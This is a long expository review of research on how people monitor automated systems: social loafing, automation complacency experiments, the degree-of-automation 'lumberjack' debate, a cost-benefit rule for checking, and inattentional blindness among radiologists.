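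People can also put less effort into checking when they share the job than when they do it alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this with people who watched an automated system for failures. Those who shared the job cross-checked the system less than those who worked alone, and found 25% fewer failures. A team's combined result was no better than one person's alone.

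Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of failures. If two people each take as much care and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If each person's rate drops to 60%, together they catch 84%, so the second person adds 4 percentage points instead of 16. If they also tend to miss the same failures, the second person adds even less.

Expecting feedback on individual performance can reduce loafing. When Cymek's participants expected it, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team had an advantage again. Expecting feedback also reduced loafing in another experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*.

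Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a robot. They analysed the results of 42 students who inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small window across them with the mouse to see each part clearly. One group worked alone, while the other received boards with defects already marked, apparently by an industrial robot but in fact by the experimenters. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but omitted five defects in the last quarter.

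People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. But both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it, although the statistical comparison covers only the blocks before the robot's misses. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people working after the robot kept searching the images but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

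If so, the shortcut made people less likely to notice an error rather than less likely to look where it was. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, by contrast, people checking after a human partner saw that the partner made almost no mistakes, and they carried out fewer checks over time.

The robot result needs to be replicated. The reported probability of getting such a gap by chance is 2.9%, but this appears to count gaps in only one direction. Counting both directions gives about 6%. Only one group saw marks on the boards, so the marks themselves may have drawn attention away from the unmarked defects. An earlier study, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot, found no loss of performance, though participants tended to report less effort.

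### Does the trade-off predict anything?

The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness seems to rule nothing out, because it can explain almost any accident after the event. A crew that skipped a check can be called too efficient, and a crew that ran out of time while checking can be called too thorough.

Hollnagel thinks that trading thoroughness for efficiency is never wrong in itself, because the same adjustments produce the successes that nobody investigates. With hindsight, we blame people for being efficient only when it turns out badly. The NASA study gives him some support, since the deviations on its uneventful flights closely resembled the errors in accident reports. An investigator who finds that a crew skipped a check before a crash has therefore found something that probably happened on many safe flights too. This is a good argument against hasty blame, but it also means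 that the trade-off alone cannot explain why one flight crashed and others didn't.

The idea works better as a prediction about behaviour. It implies that people will drop a check sooner if it duplicates another one, and the loafing experiments mostly support this. It also implies that people will check less under pressure to produce. The NASA study counts against this, because crews on the 15 late flights did not deviate significantly more than crews on the 42 punctual ones. Lateness may be a poor measure of pressure, since some crews may have been punctual only because they hurried. But unless someone measures the pressure separately, defending the principle this way is open to the same objection as before.

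A fairer test would be to write down, before watching people work, which steps they will skip. Hounsgaard does roughly this with the 17 rules when designing a workflow, and reports that they help predict how people will depart from it, but gives no figure for how often the predictions were right. In the referral process, the spine clinic's look at the scan would have been an easy first guess for the skipped step, since two others had already checked the case and the doctors had to finish the same day.

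## Automation complacency: what the experiments show

People can easily stop checking a machine that has always worked, and researchers call this lapse automation complacency. The term originally described a state of mind. According to Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from aviation staff, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant. Because nobody can observe self-satisfaction in a cockpit, an investigator who uses this definition is liable to infer complacency from the accident and then give it as the accident's cause.

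### A definition based on behaviour

In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used a three-part definition of complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance observably suffers. Usually the person misses a system failure or notices it late.

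It is hard to set a standard for how much monitoring is enough. If the only evidence of too little monitoring is a missed failure, the definition of complacency is circular, an objection that Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Some researchers avoid this by comparing how often people look with how often they ought to look. This comparison leaves open whether looking less is ever sensible. Many experiments use a simpler comparison, with people who do the same task by hand or whose automation behaves differently.

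Complacency in this sense differs from boredom and fatigue, which are states of the person, and from trust, which is an attitude toward the system. A tired operator may still read every gauge on schedule. Someone who trusts an autopilot completely may still check it every hour because the employer insists, and more pressing work may keep someone from checking an autopilot they distrust.

### Engine gauges and two other jobs

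Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on target and the fuel tanks at the right level, while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the routine missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice and deal with it.

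For some participants, the routine caught malfunctions at a constant rate, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had no manual jobs and only watched the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

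People did best when they watched the gauges for half an hour with nothing else to do, so they could evidently read the gauges and recognise a failure. Boredom or drowsiness would have produced the opposite pattern, because this was the dullest version of the task. People did badly only when two other jobs competed for their attention. Neglecting those jobs has immediate consequences, because an unattended marker drifts off target within seconds.

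The people whose routine kept changing had the same manual jobs as the others and still caught 82%, so the others probably had enough attention for the gauges and spent it elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the wider literature also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

The 33% is an average across people whose automation was consistently good and people whose automation was consistently poor, so it doesn't show that good automation by itself makes people careless. A steady record may matter because it lets people settle on a low rate of checking. The level of reliability also has an effect. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

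The absence of competing tasks may explain an earlier null result. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch simulated air traffic as their only task, with or without an automated aid that warned when two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The aid failed twice, once early in the session and once late. The researchers expected people with the aid to handle these failures less well but found no reliable evidence that they did. However, with only two failures per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

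### The first failure

Even at its most reliable, the automated routine in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight, a rate airlines would not tolerate in an engine monitor. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once. About half of the participants who were also doing other tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than early.

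People often miss the first failure of a system that has always worked and do better on later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. The pooled flight-simulator results described earlier fit this pattern for events outside the cockpit window, but not for those inside the cockpit.

Most experiments on complacency include several failures in one session because a single failure yields only one result per person, caught or missed. By the second or third failure, a participant knows that the automation can fail. Averages from such experiments therefore probably overstate how often people catch failures in equipment that fails once in several years. The 33% detection rate from 1993 is an example. Those participants had two hours to learn that the routine missed things, and they still missed most of its failures.

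### Where the eyes go

Singh and colleagues (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the display, where people might be less likely to neglect them for other tasks, but people still caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Merritt and colleagues cite a second attempt, which also failed. They take this to mean that complacency involves more than where people look, since a person can have a gauge in view while attending to something else. In the Delft experiment, people looked at the slowest dial more often when it was in a prominent place, but they still missed most of what it showed.

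Eye-tracking studies, however, suggest that people look less. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which controllers and pilots share decisions. An automated aid predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. But they detected one particular conflict better with no aid than with an imperfect one.

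The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it, and Merritt and colleagues cite two other eye-tracking studies with similar results. So reviewers seem to miss errors at least partly because they don't look enough at the place where the error is, which is the first of their three chances to catch it. But detection could explain some of the difference, because a controller who has spotted two converging aircraft will probably keep watching them.

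A newer experiment shows more directly how a manual task affects attention. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) recorded people's eye movements while they tracked a target, monitored a system and handled radio messages in a descendant of the 1993 simulation. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictably the eyes move between parts of the screen, fell when the tracking task required more continuous monitoring. That fits the attention account, although a less varied pattern need not mean that people looked too seldom at the automated task.

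Incident reports from real flights support the same conclusion. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 reports from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the most common way people lost track of the situation. The most frequent reason for that failure was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in December 1972. The crew was busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on, and nobody noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude.

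The evidence from driving is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025) write in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was steering, but others did not.

### Experience and practice

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in both novices and experts. The controllers in the 2005 study, for instance, were fully qualified, and Merritt and colleagues cite other work with experienced operators. The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This makes sense if people learn complacency from a system that nearly always works, since more practice with such a system would reinforce it. Bahner and colleagues used a different kind of practice, in which people experienced failures during training.

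Pilots may also keep relying on automation they have seen fail. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron describes, people had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automated system. Only 35% of students used the automation in normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and its failures did not reduce the share who used it. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. They may have judged that even faulty help was worth having, so this is evidence about reliance more than about monitoring.

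### The weak link with trust

The evidence that trust causes complacency is surprisingly thin, even though trust is the obvious explanation. One difficulty with measurement is that people can be confident in technology and still watch an engine gauge properly. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire on "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to become complacent, but many of its items ask about confidence in technology, such as whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller.

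Gawron describes how Prinzel and colleagues (2001) tested the questionnaire on 40 students, who monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Students with high scores were worse at monitoring, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking. If they had neglected the automated task to concentrate on the manual ones, their tracking should have been at least as good as everyone else's.

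The same students' scores correlated at 0.60 with measured proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts (1 would be a perfect correlation). So the questionnaire may identify people whose attention generally wanders. The exact correlations are uncertain with only 40 participants, but they are high enough to make the questionnaire a poor tool for separating complacency from boredom.

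Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions about monitoring automation when busy and tested them online with 475 people. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations, with a correlation of 0.42 in the expected direction. The questions added information beyond a measure of general trust in machines. This supports treating trust and complacency as separate, but both measures were self-reported, and participants did not monitor any automation in the study.

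Studies that asked people about their trust during the task have also had inconsistent results, so a person's trust at a given moment seems to be a poor guide to whether they will catch the next failure. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked students in an air traffic simulation every three minutes how much they trusted the automation. The students resolved more of the automation's failures when their trust was higher. In the team's earlier study, people had been slower to deal with failures after their trust rose above their own average. The students also resolved fewer failures when their fatigue or workload was greater, although the earlier study had found no effect of workload.

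### More automation, harder falls?

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task a system takes over. A hospital system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, make a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through a pump. The degree rises as the system takes on later steps or does more of any one step. Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed that a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

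In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match and −1 if they are reversed. "Situation awareness" here means knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
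|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the lumberjack effect, but the results of individual experiments vary widely. For example, five found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The ranking also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

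Onnasch and colleagues suggested that the danger grows sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that line, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence for a sharp boundary than it appears.

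The experiments in the second row of the table also measure how well people take over when automation breaks down completely, which is different from complacency. Someone can notice the breakdown immediately and still do badly because they are out of practice or don't know the current state of the system. This can happen even to a person with only one task, who is able to watch the automation closely. That may be why the number of tasks made no clear difference in the meta-analysis, although it was decisive in 1993.

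### The dispute over professionals

The main challenge came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in realistic simulators. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel working outside their own field. The four gave little support to the lumberjack effect. In one, airline pilots performed better with higher degrees of automation when the automation worked, but another found the reverse. None of the four found a loss of situation awareness or worse performance after a breakdown.

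One of the four was Metzger and Parasuraman's study, which scored zero on every measure because the meta-analysis counted differences that were not statistically significant as zero. The controllers did detect the critical conflict better without the aid, but not significantly so. The same experiment therefore appears in the literature both as evidence that experts become complacent and as evidence that they don't, though it is weak evidence for either.

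Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness was predicted to fall as the degree of automation increased, but it rose. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

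Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections to Jamieson and Skraaning's study. A valve in the plant failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. The study measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, which an experienced operator may know without knowing what the readings currently are. With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It did not measure performance in normal conditions, so it could not show a trade-off. Finally, the operators' ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, a result Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

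The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks, because reviewers also need to catch failures that start outside the automation. The autopilot of the Royal Majesty also worked as designed after a cable outside it came loose, and the officers' dependence on it was still disastrous. The objections about situation awareness and the number of crews are harder to answer. Knowing which readings matter would not have told a crew that the valve was open. A result from eight crews can rule out a very large effect, but hardly a moderate one.

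Jamieson and Skraaning maintained in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), that designers still lack evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues agree that the meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they call the question open. That seems right. Accidents such as the one near Miami show that professionals can miss failures of automation, but without a comparison with crews who had less automation, we can't tell from them whether a higher degree of it makes such misses more likely.

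Griffiths and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2025, though again with students. For half of the 204 participants, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the two aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participants had to judge whether each pair would come too close. Everyone also had to accept aircraft into the sector and hand them on. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

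People with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than people whose automation did the whole job, as expected from the lumberjack effect. With 102 people in each group, this result is much less likely to be an accident of a small sample. But people with the highlighting had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout the session, and response times alone cannot show whether they were faster because they were in practice, because they were watching more closely, or both.

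## When checking less is reasonable and when it is a fault

The people who caught only a third of the failures in the 1993 experiment did badly compared with those whose automation kept changing in reliability. But Parasuraman and colleagues had not worked out how often participants should have checked the gauges. The participants may have been careless, or they may have divided their attention sensibly among their three jobs and still missed failures.

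### An ideal monitor also misses failures

Neville Moray, who had questioned what pilots' eye movements reveal about the importance of their instruments, made the case for the second possibility with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and developed it in 2003. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can attend to only a little at a time, so each look at one system comes at the expense of another.
2. A reliable system seldom fails, so a look at it seldom reveals anything.
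3. Someone who uses limited attention well will therefore look at a reliable system only rarely.
4. A system can fail between two looks, and the next look may come too late.

So even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, and a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator has to know how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray also named the opposite mistake, scepticism, which is looking too often. He and Inagaki disliked the blame that the word "complacency" carries. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

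Moray and Inagaki took the best checking rate from the sampling theorem, which Senders had tested with dials. Suppose that a dial's bandwidth requires one look every ten seconds, and that a fault makes the pointer jump for two seconds and then return to normal. An observer who looks exactly on schedule will catch the jump one time in five.

The example supports the argument but also shows a limit of the theorem, which covers only signals that stay within the stated bandwidth. A two-second jump is much too fast for that. To choose the right rate, the observer would have to know the frequencies of a failure before it happened. Engineers can measure how fast a pointer normally drifts, but the GPS cable on the Royal Majesty came loose once, and a wrong reference in a report doesn't vary over time at all. The theorem also leaves out the effort of looking, so it gives the same rate for a gauge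 in front of the operator as for one at the far end of the plant.

Moray and Inagaki's conclusion about missed failures holds without the theorem. The step from "seldom fails" to "should seldom be checked" is more doubtful, because it leaves out how much harm a failure would do. An oxygen supply, for example, may need constant monitoring even if it almost never fails.

### What a check is worth

A simple rule includes both the harm and the cost of looking. Check a place when

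p × f × L > c,

where p is the chance that the place contains an error, f is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking.

This example returns to the reviewer of the long report, with invented numbers. Fixing a missed wrong reference later takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. Opening the source takes 5 minutes, and a reviewer who opens it spots 80% of wrong references.

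| Chance that a reference is wrong | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the reviewer's belief) | 0.8 minutes | 5 minutes | Skip |
| 0.00625 (break-even) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Either |
| 0.02 (the true rate) | 16 minutes | 5 minutes | Check |

The reviewer doesn't open the sources because they assume that one reference in 1,000 is wrong. Skipping the checks would be right at that rate, but one in 50 is wrong, so each skipped check loses 11 minutes on average. Over 200 references, that comes to 2,200 minutes, or more than four working days.

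The loss depends on what other people do, which makes it harder to estimate than it looks in the table. If a copy editor would catch nine out of ten wrong references with little effort, the reviewer's check avoids a loss of only about 100 minutes. At the true error rate, the check then saves an average of 1.6 minutes, so skipping it is correct. Skipping it is no longer correct if the copy editor doesn't open the sources either, trusting that the reviewer has.

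The reviewer who spends time on a check is often not the person who would lose money if an error got through. A reviewer paid per report can earn more by skipping a check that the report's readers would have paid for. That looks more like a fault in the arrangement than in the reviewer's attention, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's point about poor design.

In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance describes, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that safety investigators stop using the label "complacency" and ask about risk perception and risk tolerance instead. If one reference in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who checks none because they think the rate is one in 1,000 misperceives the risk, and would presumably start checking if someone showed them the true rate. If they already know the rate and still check none, they are tolerating the risk, so telling them the rate again won't help.

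### Beliefs about places nobody checks

A reviewer who never opens the references will find no wrong ones, whether one in 1,000 is wrong or one in 50. Finding none is therefore no evidence for either rate, and a mistaken belief that errors are rare can last indefinitely. Checking too much is easier to correct, because the reviewer can see how seldom the extra checks find an error.

A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate may still do better to skip a check. Suppose they think it 95% likely that one reference in 1,000 is wrong and 5% likely that one in 50 is. The average chance of an error is then about 0.002, and a check saves about 1.6 minutes on average, so by the rule they should still skip it. If they open one reference anyway and find that it is wrong, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the higher rate from 5% to 51%. Checking the next reference now saves 8.6 minutes on average,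 so they should start checking the remaining references.

The rule as stated accounts only for the error in the place being checked and omits the benefit of learning about similar places. That benefit is one argument for checking some places at random, even where errors seem very unlikely.

Learning this way can be slow. If one reference in 50 is wrong and checking catches 80% of errors, a reviewer needs 43 checks, or about three and a half hours, for an even chance of finding at least one error. A reviewer who checks one reference in 20 would get through 860 references before reaching that point.

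Consequences sometimes reveal an error that nobody looked for, such as when a reader complains. The absence of consequences is much less informative, as the circular-saw operator found out. Aerossurance describes a railway near miss at Bessacarr, in northern England, in May 2015, in which a team of track workers relied on an even shorter record of safety. They had walked back from their worksite unharmed while trains were still running, and after lunch they assumed they could do so again. All of them later agreed that complacency had been a factor.

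### The cheapest way to divide attention

To find out whether people in an experiment monitored too little, researchers must calculate how they should have monitored. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by modelling a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. The division with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was.

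Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with the conclusion that complacency had caused the poor monitoring.

They have a point, because people who are growing careless should get worse the longer the automation performs well, and these people got better. But complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense depends on whether monitoring falls below a standard, and a person can still be below it after improving for an hour. A high cost also doesn't show what kind of mistake people made, since they could have looked too seldom, too often or at the wrong moments.

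The model's first result also seems to conflict with Moray and Inagaki's view that reliable systems should be checked less often, but the cost-benefit rule suggests one way to reconcile the two. If the break-even point is near the 0.6% of the invented example, even the better routine in the 1993 experiment failed far too often to go unchecked. Equipment that fails once in several years might be below that point. So the result may hold for automation in laboratory experiments but not for a good autopilot.

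### Counting what people inspect

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experimental answer to Moray. They counted what people inspected before accepting a computer's diagnosis and compared it with what people needed to inspect to be sure the diagnosis was right, instead of inferring complacency from a missed failure.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey from the same year, describes the method. Participants supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which controls conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for repairing it. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten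 seconds. The record of clicks therefore shows which readings each person opened. Participants also have two side tasks, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol when it appears.

For every possible diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it or rule it out. The verification score is the share of these readings that a participant opened. A score of 0 means the participant accepted the diagnosis blindly, and 1 means they verified it fully.

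In an experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail, but only some of them encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Both groups opened fewer readings than full verification required, though those who had encountered failures opened more than those who had only been warned. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (21%) followed it, and they tended to have verified less.

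The companion study used a different kind of training failure. For about half of the participants, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten training faults. The rest trained with an aid that worked perfectly. Everyone then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Results for the 23 engineering students | Warned only | Warned and met silent faults in training |
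|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |

A warning helped people much less than experiencing a single failure did. After the warned group went through one silent fault, they handled the next about as well as the others did. We would expect this if people decide how often to check based on how often they have seen the aid fail.

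However, people who had met silent faults did not check the diagnoses any more carefully. Participants in both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings on average, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. In the experiment with wrong diagnoses in training, by contrast, people checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the rest of the system more while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with Muir and Moray's earlier finding that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. If the result from Bahner and colleagues is more typical, a reviewer who catches an AI system making arithmetic mistakes may check its sums from then on and still not open its references.

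It is debatable whether these participants were to blame. By the last fault, those who had trained with a perfect aid had seen it give 21 correct diagnoses in a row. That seems a good reason to trust it, although an aid that is wrong 13% of the time would manage such a run about once in twenty attempts. Following a wrong diagnosis may also have done little harm. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right, so an operator who skips the check learns of a wrong diagnosis fairly soon, unlike the reviewer with the references. But opening a reading took only a click, and the researchers had told participants to cross-check the aid. The verification score measures how far people fell short of certainty, which is a clear standard but stricter than the cost-benefit rule.

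Two other results from the companion study support Moray's warning about judging people by their misses. Participants who overlooked the first silent fault had not monitored measurably less than those who caught it, though with 23 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis had generally been more thorough, opening 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults against 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

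### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that researchers who invoke complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts they can measure. They also argued that no evidence could disprove such explanations, and that researchers apply the concept to situations it was never meant for. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of what people do.

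Accident reports provide plenty of support for the charge of complacency. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them. An Aerossurance article concedes that investigators may have used it as a convenient label. The article also quotes a 1981 paper by Earl Wiener in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. A lack of any of these can also explain an accident, so an investigator with this theory could always find an explanation, whether the worker had them or lacked them.

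Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can distinguish all three from performance and measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. They also rejected the claim that these concepts cannot be falsified. Complacency is not one of the three, and the defence of trust supports it only a little, because trust is a poor predictor of who will miss a failure.

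The dispute has continued. De Winter and Eisma (2024) cited the 2004 critique in a pessimistic paper about the state of the field, published in *Ergonomics & Human factors*. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, replied that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had "thoroughly debunked" it. They cite Endsley's review of 243 studies, which found that objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with an average correlation of 0.46. That is a respectable defence of situation awareness, but it has no bearing on whether complacency explains anything.

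In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended their complaint to the whole discipline. They argue that it treats people as unreliable machine parts, when systems work only because people adapt. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after software pushed the nose down. Neither pilots nor airlines had known the software existed. It makes no sense to call those pilots complacent, because there is no correct rate for monitoring something they had not been told about.

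Dekker and Hollnagel are right that blaming an accident on complacency often involves circular reasoning. But their claim that no evidence could count against complacency does not hold for the experiments by Bahner and her colleagues, where a participant who opens every relevant reading scores 1 and is not counted as complacent, whatever happens next. Those experiments also do roughly what Dekker and Hollnagel had asked for, since they record what people do without making claims about their state of mind.

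Moray and Inagaki established that missing a failure does not prove poor monitoring, but they did not establish that people who miss failures usually monitor well. Experimenters have shown that people check less often than they would need to check to be certain of catching every failure, and less often than researchers told them to. It is still mostly unknown whether people also check less than is worthwhile. To find out, an experimenter would have to set the failure rate, set the harm from a missed failure and the burden of each check in the same units, let participants learn all three, and count the checks.

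## Missing errors in plain view

A record of clicks shows which readings a person opened, but not whether the person took them in. Some people in the Bahner experiments followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to refute it. Psychologists have studied three main reasons why people miss errors in front of them: their attention is on something else, errors are rare, and they have just found a different error.

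### Gorillas and tumours

In 1999 Simons and Chabris showed people a film of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count the white team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the game and beat her chest. About half the viewers did not notice her. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something visible, even when looking straight at it, because attention is on something else.

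Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried the same thing on 24 radiologists who were looking for lung nodules in CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, reports that 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

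Radiologists can also miss unexpected findings that, unlike a gorilla, matter to a patient's health. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast tumour 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. When asked afterwards, 66% of the radiologists said this scan showed no signs of breast cancer, and 30% said it showed no swollen lymph nodes.

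Another 30 radiologists looked at the same scan with a checklist of possible findings that included both abnormalities. Only 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes. The comparison isn't perfect, because this group worked online and had less to do, since they did not have to mark each nodule. Still, the tumour was clearly easy to see for someone who had it in mind. Hults and colleagues describe a similar gap in a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists who were looking for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients.

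What people are looking for affects what else they notice. In laboratory versions of the task, people who follow black shapes and ignore white ones are more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they follow white shapes. Hults and colleagues suggest that the radiologists missed the tumour more often than the lymph nodes because the tumour lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it.

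The amount of work also affects what people notice. In one experiment in the review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture. Of those who just watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments. In another, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of the two. The 15 whose display outlined the anatomy over the picture steered more accurately, but only 1 of them noticed either.

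More time does little to help people notice something unexpected. Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, found that people who notice an unexpected object do so soon after it appears. Keeping it on the screen two or three times as long barely changed how many noticed it. Their objects appeared during a task that kept people busy throughout, so a reviewer who rereads a page with a different question in mind may still see more.

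### Does experience protect people?

In the tumour study, radiologists who missed the tumour had about as many years of experience as those who reported it, and were about as good at finding nodules. Williams and colleagues calculated that the data on experience were about three times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did. This is moderate evidence that experience made no difference, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

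Studies of other professions give mixed results on whether experience helps people notice unexpected things. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. In a survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 34 reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and the more experienced respondents did no better. One possible explanation is that experience teaches people what to expect in their work, which would help police officers notice a gun in a car but not help anaesthesiologists notice a gorilla in an X-ray.

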